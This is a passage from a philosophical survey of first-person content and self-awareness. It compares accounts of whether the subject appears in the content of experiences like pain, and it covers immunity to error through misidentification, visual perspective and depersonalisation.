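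Sharing a content in this sense is not the same as agreeing, and Caie and Ninan object to properties as the objects of belief on this basis. Their objection has less force against properties as the contents of aches, because two people with aches are not expressing opinions.

The accounts also differ over whether Bea could replace Anna in the content. On the first account she could, because Anna is part of the content. Replacing her with Bea gives the content that Bea has an ache, which is what Anna thinks when she thinks about Bea's ache. On the second account the content leaves the person's place open, but only the person doing the self-ascribing can fill it. So for Anna to think that Bea has an ache, on Lewis's view, she must self-ascribe a more complicated property, such as sitting beside exactly one person, who has an ache.

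Defenders of the third account disagree on this point. Recanati often describes the content as a property, which has a place for whoever has it, while O'Conaill's "now it is painful" has no such place. Recanati calls contents of this simple kind *thetic*, a term from Brentano's tradition. A thetic content corresponds to a predicate alone, whereas a *categoric* content also includes something the predicate applies to.

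These differences affect how Anna can infer that someone is in pain. On every account, this conclusion must be true whenever her awareness is correct. On the first account, she can reach it by replacing the component that stands for her with "someone". If the content is only "pain", it has no such component, so she must either move directly from "pain" to "someone is in pain" or first form the thought "I am in pain".

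Counting is harder still without a component for the subject. To work out that two people have aches, Anna must represent herself and Bea as different people who each have one. From "pain" and "pain" she could not tell whether two people were in pain or one person had two pains. Other inferences are easy even without such a component. If Anna feels pain and nausea, she can conclude "pain and nausea" without checking that the same person has both, since both feelings concern her.

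### Whether the second and third accounts are rivals

Both accounts leave Anna out of the content and make the correctness of her awareness depend on her. In the lecture handout *Indexicals & De Se Attitudes*, Holton (2005) says that Lewis does not need to put the first-person element into the content, because he puts it into the attitude. Recanati uses both descriptions, saying first that the thinker serves as the circumstance for evaluating the content and then, "in slightly different terms", that the content is a property the thinker self-ascribes.

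For Anna's ache at noon, the two descriptions can even be mathematically equivalent. Suppose "pain" holds at a world, a time and an individual if and only if that individual has an ache at that time in that world. The set of triples at which "pain" holds is then the same set that represents Lewis's property. Anyone who identifies contents with such sets must say that both descriptions give the same content. Only someone who thinks contents have a finer structure than these sets can still ask whether this content contains an open place for a person.

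Lewis treats every belief as a self-ascription, a view Recanati calls *Egocentrism*. Recanati adds a variety of modes. So if Anna's ache has gone by one o'clock and she remembers it then, Recanati can keep the content "pain", while Lewis must change it to the property of *having had* an ache.

Recanati thinks only Egocentrism prevents Lewis from adopting the simpler contents. This seems right about memory, but not about perception. Suppose Bea sees Anna wince. As with the dancing man, Lewis would include the seeing in the content and Recanati would not. But Egocentrism requires only that the content be a property of Bea. Living in a world where Anna is wincing is such a property, and it does not involve seeing.

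Lewis avoids it for a different reason. He thinks beliefs are "in the head", and what is in Bea's head might be the same if she had seen Anna's twin wince, so the content of her belief should not include Anna herself. Jackson and Stoljar, in *Understanding self-ascription*, separate Lewis's proposal about beliefs concerning oneself from the one about beliefs concerning particular things. They treat the first as central to his theory and trace the worry that every belief is about the believer to the second. A follower of Lewis could therefore give up the second proposal and agree with Recanati about what Bea sees, while still disagreeing with him about what Anna remembers.

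Treating the accounts as two notations for one view would hide both this disagreement and another about awareness of oneself. Sebastián holds that self-attribution in experience makes Anna aware of herself, while the circumstance version of the third account includes only the claim that her awareness occurs in her. The two views can assign the same set as the content of her awareness and still differ on whether she is aware of herself.

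Holton also asks whether self-ascribing a property is the same as thinking "I am" followed by that property. If it is, the second account risks becoming the first, since "I" seems to stand for someone. Recanati shows how Lewis could keep the two accounts distinct. To be in pain in the simple way is to self-ascribe having an ache. To think explicitly "I have an ache" is to self-ascribe being *identical to someone* who has an ache. Anyone with one of these properties has the other, but only the second involves picking out a person.

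### "She aches and I do not"

Suppose Anna is again the only one with an ache. Bea sees her bent over and thinks, "She aches and I do not." If Bea could represent Anna's ache only as "pain", her thought would be "pain and no pain", which cannot be true of any situation, so something in the thought must stand for Anna.

It is less obvious that anything has to stand for Bea. The content could be "Anna is in pain, and no pain", with the second half concerning Bea because the thought is hers. This holds of Bea's situation if and only if Anna aches and Bea does not, which is the right condition. A Z-lander who heard about a storm elsewhere could similarly think that it was raining there and dry, without representing Z-land. Lewis can also give the thought a content with no component for Bea:

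$$\{(w,t,x) : \text{the person } x \text{ is looking at aches at } t \text{ in } w, \text{ and } x \text{ does not}\}$$

So the contrast can have the right truth condition without an explicit "I". But Bea needs an explicit "I" when she reasons from the contrast. She might conclude that exactly one of them aches, wonder whether Anna would have got her a glass of water if their positions were reversed, or realise that Anna can think of *her* as "she". Each of these thoughts requires Bea to treat herself and Anna as two instances of the same kind of thing, a person who may or may not have an ache. A thinker therefore has to represent herself explicitly when she counts herself among the individuals who might have a property.

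### Musholt on distinguishing oneself from others

Musholt (2012), in *Self-consciousness and intersubjectivity*, argues that the self becomes part of the content of thought only through comparisons like Bea's. She borrows a test for explicit representation from the psychologists Dienes and Perner. A person represents a fact explicitly if they have an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. They represent it implicitly if their state conveys it only through how the state functions.

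By this test, Anna could represent her ache in three increasingly explicit ways. She might represent only the disturbance in her stomach. She might also represent that this is a feeling, rather than a memory or a worry. Or she might represent both of these and also that *she* is the one who has the feeling. Musholt applies the same distinctions to seeing a red lamp. A person reporting on the lamp must represent the lamp, but need not represent that they are seeing it.

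Musholt thinks that Anna does not need to go beyond the first way while she is only dealing with her own stomach. Bodily experience gives Anna information about only one body, so she does not have to keep track of whose it is. In her blog post *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, Musholt adds that representing itself would be an unnecessary burden for an organism where successful action does not require it. This makes the simpler content plausible, but it does not prove that Anna's experience has only that content.

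According to Musholt, the need arises when people's perspectives differ. Suppose she can see a book on the table, but an object blocks someone else's view of it. When she notices this, she may judge that *she* can see the book and the other person cannot. In her post *Self and Others*, Musholt compares this with places and times. Explicit reference to oneself makes sense only for a being aware of other subjects, just as explicit reference to a place makes sense only for a being aware of other places.

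Musholt supports the argument with studies of children. At nine to twelve months, infants follow other people's gaze and look at their mother's face before crossing an apparent drop. She thinks they can do this by sharing the other person's attention or emotion, without representing it as belonging to someone else. Ten-month-olds look where a person is looking and where she is reaching, but they do not predict that she will reach for what she is looking at. In their second year, children begin to comfort people who are upset, whereas younger infants tend just to become upset themselves. At around four, children understand that beliefs can be false.

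Comforting is the closest of these to Bea's thought, because the child has to treat the distress as someone else's. But the child may need to represent only the other person, as in "Anna is in pain, and no pain". Children also begin to recognise themselves in mirrors in their second year, which is better evidence that they represent themselves. The timing fits Musholt's claim that awareness of oneself and awareness of others develop together, though it does not show that either requires the other.

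In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Musholt's later book, *Thinking about Oneself*, objects that her conclusion depends on defining self-consciousness as the ability to think "I"-thoughts. If implicit information about oneself also counts as a primitive kind of self-consciousness, only a sophisticated kind depends on other people. The reviewer also mentions evidence that newborns can distinguish their own bodies from other people's, which is hard to reconcile with Musholt's claim that there is no such distinction at birth.

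The complaint about the definition doesn't affect Musholt's claim about content, since she could drop the word "self-consciousness" and still say that only comparison with others brings the self into the content. A commenter on *Self and Others* addresses that claim directly by asking whether a creature might first need to represent itself in order to distinguish itself from the *world*. For example, a castaway who hears a groan might wonder whether she or the wind made it, so she has a use for "I" even if she has never met another person. Musholt allows that there may be room for a more basic representation of this kind.

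### Peacocke's degrees of self-representation

Peacocke brings the self into content at an earlier stage than Musholt does. Schellenberg (2016), in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content*, sets out the three degrees of self-representation that Peacocke distinguishes in *The Mirror of the World* (2014). A creature at Degree 0 is conscious and represents the places and objects around it, but never represents itself. Peacocke imagines one that drifts through a liquid, absorbs food as it passes, and releases chemicals when something with a dangerous shape comes close. A creature at Degree 1 perceives a tree as in front of *it*, but has no concept of itself. A creature at Degree 2 has the concept "I".

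The first account can draw on Peacocke's Degree 1, which offers a component that represents the subject without requiring much intelligence. This component refers to whoever has the mental state without describing them. A review of *The Mirror of the World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Peacocke's claim that a squirrel, an octopus and a human can share the same type of first-person content. They share only the type, because the correctness condition of each one's content concerns a different subject.

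Peacocke can also answer the Humean objection that people find no self among the things they are aware of. In a reply to Naomi Eilan, he distinguishes what a person perceives from how the perception presents it. A person may perceive only a house, while their experience presents the house as in front of *them*. Similarly, Anna might find only an ache, even though the content of her awareness also includes her.

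Schellenberg thinks that creatures at Degree 0 could do much more than Peacocke allows. She compares five kinds of map. One leaves the creature's position unmarked, one marks it with an unlabelled dot, and the others label the dot with a name (such as "Sam"), with "here", or with "me". Peacocke holds that a creature that acts by moving its body needs "me", but Schellenberg argues that "here" is enough. To see that a coin viewed at an angle is round, a perceiver must represent directions such as up and left, and the point from which she is looking and would reach for the coin. But she need not represent that point as the place where *she* is.

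Schellenberg applies the same reasoning to pain. She argues that a creature can be aware of a pain in its toe without being aware that it is experiencing the pain. Otherwise every animal that feels pain would have to be able to represent itself, and she thinks many animals cannot. This is a good objection to anyone who says that feeling pain requires the concept "I". It is less effective against Peacocke's Degree 1, since he is willing to attribute first-person content to an octopus.

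Her stronger objection is that "me" adds nothing that a perceiving and acting creature needs. She does mention that the label makes it possible to represent others as angry at *oneself* and not just at this place. If Anna recorded only that Bea was angry at a certain chair, she might feel safe after moving to another one. She could instead record just that Bea was angry, and keep away from her. But to work out that Bea will follow her and leave everyone else alone, Anna has to represent herself as one of the people Bea might be angry with.

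## Why some first-person judgements cannot be about the wrong person

Once Anna represents herself as one person among several, she can mistake someone else for herself. Ismael's *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* quotes an example of this kind of mistake from Wittgenstein's *The Blue Book*. After an accident, a man feels a pain in his arm, sees his neighbour's broken arm and takes it for his own. He is right that someone's arm is broken but wrong about whose. A man who says he has toothache cannot make such a mistake, because he has not first recognised someone as the sufferer. Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsensical to ask whether he was sure that *he* was the one in pain.

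Sydney Shoemaker developed this contrast into the notion of *immunity to error through misidentification*. *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification* (García-Carpintero, 2015) quotes Shoemaker's definition of the error. The statement "*a* is F" is open to this error if a speaker could know that some particular thing is F, but wrongly assert "*a* is F" only because he mistakes that thing for *a*. A judgement is immune if it cannot go wrong in this way, though it may go wrong in others. For example, a man may mistake sinus pain for toothache, but he has not mistaken someone else's pain for his own.

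Whether a judgement is immune depends on the thinker's grounds for it. Someone who feels the position of their legs cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?", but someone who sees crossed legs in a mirror can. Recanati (2012), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, points out that a person who says "I see that my legs are crossed" in front of a mirror may be wrong about whose legs they are, but not about who is seeing them.

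A good account of first-person content should explain which judgements have this immunity and why. A person can think "My legs are crossed" on either basis, and the content of the thought may be the same both times. The explanation of why only one of these judgements is immune must therefore come from the experience behind the judgement, or from how the judgement is based on that experience, rather than from the judgement's content.

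### From a selfless ache to "I ache"

Recanati once held that only thoughts with no component for the thinker are immune. He changed his mind because of cases like the following. Someone asks who in the room has crossed legs, and a woman answers, "Peter, Jim and me." She has looked at Peter and Jim but felt her own legs. She refers to herself as explicitly as she refers to them, yet she cannot have misidentified herself. Recanati now requires only that the *experience* behind the judgement have no subject in its content. Applied to an ache, his explanation has five steps:

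1. The content of the experience is just the ache, with no component for the person who has it.
2. The mode of the experience fixes that person as the one it concerns.
3. The person forms a simple judgement with the same content, which also concerns them without representing them.
4. The person can then judge "I ache", which makes explicit what the mode had already fixed.
5. No step relies on a premise of the form "I am that person", so there is no identification to get wrong.

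Recanati calls the fourth step *Reflection*. He compares it with moving from "It is raining" to "It is raining here", which requires the concept *here* but no further evidence. To conclude that it is raining in Cajarc, a person would also have to believe that they were in Cajarc, which could be false. Similarly, Recanati can judge "I am standing" just from feeling that he is standing, but to judge "François Recanati is standing" he must also believe that he is François Recanati.

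### Immune judgements about other things

Wright (2012), in *Reflections on François Recanati's 'Immunity to error through misidentification'*, agrees that immune judgements do not rest on an identification, as step 5 says. But he denies that this requires the experience to leave out its subject, as step 1 says it does. He imagines walking in a New York park and seeing, some way off, a woman in an enormous red hat, whom he takes to be his Aunt Lillian. His belief that Aunt Lillian is wearing an extraordinary hat rests on an inference of this form:

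$$b \text{ is } F, \qquad a = b, \qquad \text{so } a \text{ is } F.$$

Here $b$ is the woman he sees and $a$ is his aunt. If the woman is someone else, the second premise is false, and he may be wrong about his aunt. But the judgement "That woman is wearing an extraordinary hat" does not depend on the second premise, so it is immune even though the woman is part of what he sees.

"You are standing very close" is immune for the same reason. So is a judgement about the prime factors of a number, provided that the person thought of the number in only one way throughout the calculation. They may have miscalculated, but they have not confused that number with another. According to this explanation, which Wright calls the *Simple Account*, a judgement is immune when its grounds include no identification, whether it is about oneself or anything else.

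García-Carpintero makes the same objection to step 1 by separating two senses of "identification". It can mean a component of a thought that picks out what the thought is about, or a premise in the thought's justification that one thing is identical to another. Only the premise creates a risk of misidentification, and a thought can have the component without relying on the premise. So the subject could be part of an ache's content without making "I ache" any less immune to misidentification.

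Recanati tries to extend his explanation to judgements about things other than oneself. When someone smells a skunk, he suggests, the content of the experience is just "Skunk!", and the mode of smelling supplies the animal. The person can then move by Reflection to "That is a skunk", meaning the thing they smell. Wright answers that the move requires more than Reflection, because a smell may have no external source. The proposal also does not fit "You are looking lovely today", since the person addressed is plainly part of what the speaker sees.

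Wright still thinks Recanati may be partly right about the first person. When Wright watches blue tits on a bird feeder, his experience presents the birds but not himself seeing them, yet it justifies the judgement "I can see blue tits". He finds it plausible that the immunity of this judgement is connected to the subject's absence from the experience, but he objects that Recanati has not explained how.

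García-Carpintero objects instead that a judgement can lack an identity premise and still be about the wrong person. Suppose he leaves some orange segments on a dish, comes back to find them gone, and concludes that someone has eaten them. He then sees Mary holding some peel and judges that she ate them. He had no particular culprit in mind to identify with Mary, but he could still be right that someone ate the oranges and wrong that it was her. James Pryor, who drew attention to such cases, therefore proposed a stricter test. A judgement "*a* is F" is immune only if its grounds support "something is F" by supporting "*a* is F". If Anna loses her reason to think that she aches, the experience gives her no remaining reason to think that anyone does.

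Wright can accommodate these cases by adding that immune judgements do not combine separate pieces of evidence in this way. García-Carpintero replies that this describes the immune judgements without explaining why they need only one piece of evidence. Recanati does try to explain this.

### Whether the mode could deliver the wrong person

Wright also questions step 2. He imagines a text with a gap in place of every name. The sentences are in different fonts, and a key assigns a person to each font. A reader with good reason to trust the key has only one justified way to fill each gap. But if the key is wrong, the reader may be right that someone has crossed legs and wrong about who. If modes assign people to experiences as the key assigns them to fonts, Recanati has explained why Anna is justified in choosing herself, but not why she cannot be mistaken.

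Recanati would answer that proprioception, unlike the key, can carry information about only one body. Wright thinks this is true only in normal circumstances. Suppose a device sent signals from Bea's legs to Anna's brain. Anna might feel exactly as she does when her own legs are crossed and judge "My legs are crossed", when only Bea's were. If the mode depends only on what the experience is like, it is the same in both cases and cannot settle whose legs the experience concerns. Recanati could instead define the mode to include the normal connection to one's own body. But Anna could not then tell from her experience whether she was in that mode, and Wright argues that the mode can guide her judgement only if she can tell.

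Wright concludes that judgements about one's own limbs are not strictly immune. They presuppose that the body one feels is one's own, even if nobody consciously reasons from this. Shoemaker preferred to call their immunity *de facto* rather than absolute, meaning that it holds only in normal circumstances. García-Carpintero still counts de facto immunity as genuine, because people are normally entitled to accept the presupposition without evidence.

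"I ache" seems absolutely immune. If the device carried signals from Bea's stomach, Anna might wrongly judge that her own stomach was upset, but the ache would still be Anna's. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone wired to be introspectively aware of how things seem to another person. García-Carpintero replies that this makes sense only if introspection is a purely causal process, a view that most contemporary philosophers reject.

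Recanati's explanation works best for the cases with the weakest immunity. Proprioception is a clear example of a mode, but the immunity it provides is only de facto. The judgement that one has a headache seems absolutely immune, but Wright asks what the mode could be. If it is sensation in general, it is hard to see why vision and touch, which are both kinds of sensation, should count as different modes.

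Anna's judgement about her ache cannot be about the wrong person because she can be inwardly aware only of her own aches. Kriegel could appeal to his "in me" mode instead, but if Anna's awareness is limited in this way, it is limited with or without a special mode.

### Avoiding a mistake and knowing whose ache it is

Guillot argues in *The Limits of Selflessness* that even if this explanation succeeded, it would leave out part of what needs explaining. She first considers how a theory with selfless contents might account for both kinds of immunity. Whoever has an experience is always its experiencer, which could explain why "I ache" is absolutely immune. The experiencer is normally also the person whose body and surroundings the experience concerns, but that could be someone else, as when Anna feels Bea's legs. This could explain why "My legs are crossed" is immune only de facto.

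Guillot thinks this gets the pattern right, but she points out that a stone never misidentifies itself either. What is remarkable about Anna is that she *knows* the ache is hers. Guillot therefore distinguishes two forms of immunity, following an observation by Jérôme Dokic:

- *Metaphysical immunity*: if Anna is aware of hunger through experience, that hunger could not belong to anyone else.
- *Epistemic immunity*: if Anna is aware of hunger through experience and considers whose it is, she could not fail to know that it is hers.

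A selfless content whose subject never varies can explain metaphysical immunity. In earlier work, Recanati tried to explain epistemic immunity by appealing to modes. His idea was that a person who has a content in one of these modes thereby knows that it concerns them. Guillot objects that people are often less sure of the mode than of who is thinking. Someone with a vivid scene in mind may wonder whether it is a memory, last night's dream or something they made up, without doubting who is having it. So their knowledge of who is thinking cannot rest on their knowledge of the mode.

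Recanati can reply with his later account of Reflection, which holds that concerning the thinker is part of what makes the simple judgement the judgement it is. Anna therefore needs no premise about the mode, and need not classify her state before she judges "I ache". If moving from the simple judgement to "I ache" can never take her from a correct judgement to a false one, it is a plausible source of knowledge. But this does not explain how she understands that "I" stands for the one who is aching. Wright suspects that Reflection may be no more than having learned to use "I" when one has experiences of a certain kind. If so, much of the explanation lies in Anna's training and her mastery of "I", and someone who thinks that the ache represents her can also appeal to these.

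The other privilege Guillot considers is the extra knowledge that first-person thoughts provide. Defenders of centred contents explain what Lewis's two gods lack by saying that such contents divide up the possibilities more finely than ordinary propositions do. Guillot answers that this lets the *theorist* describe the gods more finely, but that each god's own representation contains less than it would if it also represented him. A defender can appeal to the representation together with its context. Guillot replies that the theory must then explain how the two interact, and that this explanation, rather than the subject's absence from the representation, would account for the extra knowledge.

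Guillot (2023) has since proposed, in *The Phenomenal Concept of Self and First-Person Epistemology*, that the concept of self is a kind of phenomenal concept, anchored in a person's experience of themselves. She uses this idea to explain the epistemic privileges of first-person thought. If people do experience themselves, that experience gives Anna a basis for knowing that an ache is hers, which the content "pain" does not give her. But Guillot's proposal requires the self-experience that Hume said he could not find.

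### Self-ascription and the rule for "I"

On the second account, Anna self-ascribes having an ache without picking anyone out, so she has no one to misidentify. But self-ascription alone cannot distinguish immune judgements from others, because on Lewis's view every belief is a self-ascription. The account can say that someone at a mirror self-ascribes seeing a person with crossed legs, self-ascribes being that person, and concludes that their own legs are crossed. The second self-ascription may be false, but someone who feels that their legs are crossed does not need it. This explains the difference in the same way as the Simple Account, by saying that immune judgements do not rest on an identification.

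On the first account, if the component that stands for Anna refers by a rule, as "I" does, her judgement "I ache" needs no identity premise. García-Carpintero develops a similar idea for judgements. He compares "I" with "Julius", Gareth Evans's name for whoever invented the zip. Someone who understands the name cannot be right that a single person invented the zip but wrong that it was Julius, because the name refers to whoever did. Similarly, a thinker's concept of self presupposes that it refers to the subject of the thought in which it occurs, which makes "I am thinking this thought" absolutely immune.

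The rule is not enough for "I have toothache", because it connects "I" with the person making the judgement, not the person who has the toothache. García-Carpintero adds a theory of introspection on which the pain is part of the judgement about it. A person can then introspect only their own pains, so whoever makes the judgement must be the person in pain. The first account can use this theory to explain absolute immunity, but defenders of the other two accounts can accept it too, since it does not require the pain itself to represent anyone.

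### Passing from one medium to another

Ismael offers a further option, that immunity is an artefact of the transition between representational media. A ship's compass illustrates how this could happen. The compass has no mark for the ship, since it only ever shows the heading of the ship it is on. The ship's log records the headings of several ships, so every entry needs a word for the ship it concerns. An officer who reads the compass and writes "Our heading is north-east" adds the word "our" without identifying any ship. If the officer had taken the heading from a radar screen showing several ships, they could have picked out the wrong one.

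An ache might be like the compass and "I ache" like the entry in the log. The first-person component would then come in because in thought, unlike in an ache, we have to keep track of many people. This view is close to Recanati's Reflection but requires no special mode, so it also suits the version of the third account on which the circumstance alone fixes the subject. It fits Musholt's suggestion that people need to represent themselves when they compare themselves with others.

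Someone could connect the compass display to another ship, and the officer would then write a false entry for the same reason that Anna would misjudge whose legs were crossed. The change of medium can therefore explain de facto immunity, but explaining immunity for aches would also require the claim that nobody can be inwardly aware of another person's ache.

### Thoughts that seem to belong to someone else

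Some people with schizophrenia report *thought insertion*, in which they are aware of certain thoughts but attribute them to someone else. If such reports make sense, being aware of a thought from the inside may not guarantee that it is one's own.

The error that Shoemaker defined is a false judgement of the form "I am F". These patients do not make it, because they *deny* that they are the ones thinking. But if their denial is intelligible, the opposite mistake seems possible too. Someone could judge "I am thinking this" and be right that somebody is thinking it but wrong about who.

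The main reply is that a thought can be someone's own in two senses. In one sense, a thought belongs to whoever introspects it, and nobody can be wrong about that. In the other, it belongs to whoever actively thinks it, as people do when they make a judgement. García-Carpintero refers to a debate between Annalisa Coliva and John Campbell about this distinction.

Suppose the words "I am good and omnipotent" run through a woman's mind, and she worries that a scientist controlling her brain has planted them. She is aware of a passive episode of inner speech and accepts that it is hers, but she disowns the judgement that those words would normally express. "These words are going through my mind" therefore remains absolutely immune, while "I am judging that I am good and omnipotent" is immune only in normal circumstances.

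García-Carpintero does not claim to know whether this describes the patients accurately, but he thinks it fits the data and a tendency in psychiatry to treat delusions as rational responses to strange experiences. He treats in the same way the case of a patient with somatoparaphrenia, a condition in which people disown parts of their bodies, who felt a touch in her arm and attributed the sensation to her niece's arm.

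This case is harder for the reply, because feeling a touch is not an action. If the patient means only that the arm is her niece's, her mistake is like that of Wittgenstein's man with the broken arm, and the sensation can still be hers. If she means that her niece is having the sensation, a defender of absolute immunity must say that the patient has misdescribed her experience. Conditions such as depersonalisation, in which experience itself may lose its sense of a subject, raise a separate question.

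### How much immunity can decide

Immunity supports Recanati's selfless contents less than he hoped. All three accounts can explain why "I ache" does not rest on an identification, and all three can add that people are inwardly aware only of their own aches. This added claim explains why "I ache" is absolutely immune, and none of the accounts derives it from what the ache represents.

Immunity counts against some versions of the first account. If an ache represented its owner only by a description or a recognisable feature, Anna would need the premise that she was the person who fitted it, and "I ache" would be open to misidentification. The first account therefore needs a component that refers by a rule, as "I" does. The third account needs no such component, but its content "pain" does not explain how Anna knows whose pain it is. If Reflection can provide that knowledge, immunity slightly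 favours the third account because it is simpler. It loses that advantage if the knowledge depends on experiencing oneself, as Guillot now suggests.

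## What visual perspective, depersonalisation and ego dissolution show

If people experience themselves, as Guillot proposes, they may stop doing so under some conditions. Some psychiatric patients complain that their pains no longer feel like their own, and some drug users and meditators describe experiences that seemed to belong to nobody. Such reports count against an account of inner awareness if it implies that nobody can lose what these people seem to have lost.

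### What each account predicts

Suppose the component that represents Anna disappears from her awareness of an ache, and everything else stays the same. On the first account, she would still be aware of an ache, but not of having it. Some defenders of the first account cannot accept this. On Rosenthal's theory, the ache is conscious only while Anna has a thought that she herself has it, so without the "I" the ache would become unconscious. Barbieri argues that inner awareness includes its subject by nature, so one genuine case of selfless inner awareness would refute him.

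On Sebastián's version of the second account, Anna could stop ascribing a body, a place or a past to herself and still have experiences that were like something for her. If she stopped ascribing anything at all to herself, she would have no such experiences, because Sebastián takes subjective character to consist in self-attribution.

On the circumstance version of the third account, Anna's awareness concerns her because it occurs in her, and no drug can change that. If she says that something is missing from her ache, it must be something other than what makes the ache concern her.

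If the mode fixes the subject, it is less clear whether the subject could disappear while inner awareness remained. A person can stop believing that it will rain but still imagine that it will, so content can stay the same when the mode changes. Perhaps Anna could likewise remain aware of her ache in a mode that did not represent it as hers. Kriegel cannot accept this, because he explains for-me-ness by the mode and thinks that every conscious experience has for-me-ness.

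A more flexible mode theorist could distinguish how the mode makes an ache feel from whom the ache concerns. Recanati writes, in a passage Sebastián quotes, that the mode contributes to what an experience is like because it "is something the subject is aware of". If so, the feeling that the mode contributes might fade while the ache still concerned Anna, because the ache would still occur in her.

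Rosenthal, Barbieri, Sebastián and Kriegel therefore all predict that no conscious experience is ever selfless in the sense each cares about, though they disagree about whether the subject belongs to content or mode. A selfless experience would be a problem for all four, but not for O'Conaill, who thinks the subject appears in some experiences and not in others.

### A ball coming towards the viewer

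Vision offers a test that doesn't require anyone to lose their sense of self. Seeing a cup as in front seems to involve a location that the cup is in front of. Peacocke and John Schwenkler conclude that vision can represent the perceiver's location as the perceiver's own, even when none of their body is in view. The content would then be "cup in front of me".

John Campbell and Perry think that "cup in front" is enough. Mitchell's *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the 'Here-Replacement' Account* illustrates their strategy with a man who tries to lift a piece of furniture, finds it too heavy and drops it. His brother then lifts it easily. Heaviness here is a relation between an object and whoever lifts it, but the man need not have felt the furniture as heavy *for him*. He dropped it because it felt heavy, and that is enough of an explanation. Similarly, a cup can look in front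 without looking in front of anyone.

Mitchell accepts this for a cup that stays where it is, but not for a golf ball flying towards the person who sees it. Moving towards is a relation between two things, so the content must include whatever the ball is moving towards. "Ball approaching" leaves this out, and would also fit a ball approaching the green. "Ball moving towards someone" is no better, because if several golfers are standing on the fairway, it gives each of them a reason to think that someone should duck, but not a reason to duck.

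"Ball moving towards me" would solve the problem, but Mitchell argues that a simpler content does too. He proposes a component *h*, a counterpart of "here" that requires no concepts. It refers by a rule to the area, more or less extensive, that centres on the perceiver. The golfer's experience then has the content

$$\langle \text{ball moving towards } h \rangle.$$

The rule for *h* mentions the perceiver, but *h* itself has no parts, so the golfer need not represent himself to see the ball coming here. To avoid the ball, he only needs to know which place to leave, and *h* gives him that. Mitchell therefore considers "me" unnecessary, as Schellenberg did when she compared maps marked "here" with maps marked "me". He allows that emotions such as shame may require more.

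Schwenkler's example of a rotating drum is harder for Mitchell. A person stays still inside the drum and at first sees it turning. After a while the drum seems to stop and the person seems to be turning instead, even if they know this is an illusion. Schwenkler can say that the content changes from "the drum is spinning and I am stationary" to "I am spinning and the drum is stationary". Mitchell says that at first the whole visible world seems to spin relative to *h*, and then *h* seems to spin relative to the visible world. He adds that *h* can be presented as spinning even though it refers to a place, and places cannot spin.

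Skrzypulec (2023), in *Perspectival content of visual experiences*, finds this unconvincing, because the person in the drum feels that *they* are turning, not that a location is. He uses the example in a survey of theories of visual perspective, which he tests against four common intuitions:

- The perceiver has no visual appearance in their own visual experience, as a cup does.
- Moving among stationary objects feels different from staying still while objects move.
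- Objects appear in directions that help the perceiver decide how to reach them with their body.
- The layout of the visual field stays the same when the perceiver changes posture.

Skrzypulec argues that each of the main theories conflicts with at least one of these intuitions. Theories that leave out the perceiver, such as Campbell's, explain why the perceiver has no visual appearance, but not why motion in the drum seems to belong to the perceiver. Adding "I" to the content explains this apparent self-motion, but leaves it unclear why this part of a visual content contributes nothing visual. Alsmith instead relates objects to parts of the perceiver's body. This explains how vision guides reaching, but because the head and hands can move independently, it does not explain why the layout of the visual field is stable.

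Skrzypulec's solution is that these experiences combine vision with awareness of one's body. Bodily awareness can make the perceiver part of the experience without giving them a visual appearance. To explain the stable layout, he adds that vision relates objects to both the body and the structure of the visual field.

If he is right, representing a body helps to explain visual perspective, but this does not show that anyone represents the body *as their own*. Recanati holds that feeling one's legs crossed concerns oneself without representing oneself, and he could say the same of the felt body in the drum.

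Also, even if Mitchell is right that vision needs only "here", inner awareness might still include the subject. The golfer might see the ball as coming here and be inwardly aware that *he* is seeing it. Sebastián, who holds a view of this kind, compares the subject of an experience with the place from which one sees. That place affects whether a visual experience is accurate, but nobody finds a "hereness" when they introspect. He also points out that thinking about whether Madrid is the capital of Spain seems to involve no spatial perspective, although he takes such thinking to convey that one is in a certain state.

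### Pains that feel like somebody else's

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their bodies, feelings and actions. One patient said that when part of their body hurt, it felt "as if it were somebody else's pain". Others say they watch themselves act like puppets or, in severe cases, feel as if they do not exist. Billon writes in *What Is It Like to Lack Mineness?* that depersonalisation affects around 2% of the population.

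Billon uses the condition to test whether experiences normally have *mineness*, which for him is a felt feature that marks them as one's own. He did not recruit new participants. He draws on testimony that clinicians have published since the nineteenth century, and on the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, the standard questionnaire for the condition. One item on the scale is "Parts of my body feel as if they didn't belong to me". He argues in three steps:

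1. Patients complain that their awareness of themselves has changed.
2. The best explanation of these complaints is that it really has changed.
3. The best explanation of the change is that some or all of their experiences have lost mineness, partly or completely.

The third step is attractive because a loss of mineness alone could explain many complaints. A pain that loses its mineness feels like someone else's, and a hand feels alien if its sensations lose theirs. If the loss affects everything, patients may feel that they are not there at all.

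Billon thinks we should trust depersonalised patients more than people who report thought insertion, who are usually delusional. Depersonalised patients reason normally, and they get normal results on tests of how they sense and move their bodies. They say it is *as if* a hand were not theirs, while knowing that it is.

Another explanation of inserted thoughts is that patients lack only the sense of producing them. This does not explain depersonalised pain, because patients also feel detached from pains that other people inflict on them, and people do not normally feel that they produce such pains. Patients might have an additional feeling of strangeness rather than lack a feeling of ownership. Billon replies that patients describe something missing, as when one reported that there was "literally no more experience of 'me' at all".

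Billon argues that if all kinds of experience can lose mineness, then all kinds must normally have it, even though most people never notice. This is evidence against Prinz, who denies that people experience ownership. It also challenges Howell and Thompson, who doubt that experience has any such feature before people reflect on it.

Howell and Thompson say that what they call phenomenal me-ness must both contribute to what an experience is like and present or refer to the self. A constant hum in the background of all one's experiences would meet only the first condition. Depersonalisation is evidence that a background feature like this can disappear, but it does not show that the feature referred to the self. Billon notes that some early researchers explained mineness by sensations from inside the body or by emotion. If they were right, patients may have lost a familiar background of feeling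 that never represented them.

The evidence therefore does not settle whether mineness belongs to content or to mode. Billon mentions philosophers who treat it as a feature of mode that doesn't involve representing oneself. He also believes that mineness makes a person aware of themselves as the owner of an experience, which supporters of the content account would welcome. On either view, a patient whose pains lost mineness would complain that the pains felt like someone else's.

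The circumstance version has more difficulty here, because it includes no feeling that could disappear. It can still explain why the pain is the patient's, but it needs an addition to explain why the pain stopped feeling like the patient's. But Billon observes that depersonalised patients seem to know what they are feeling as easily as other people do. If so, people can know about their experiences without mineness.

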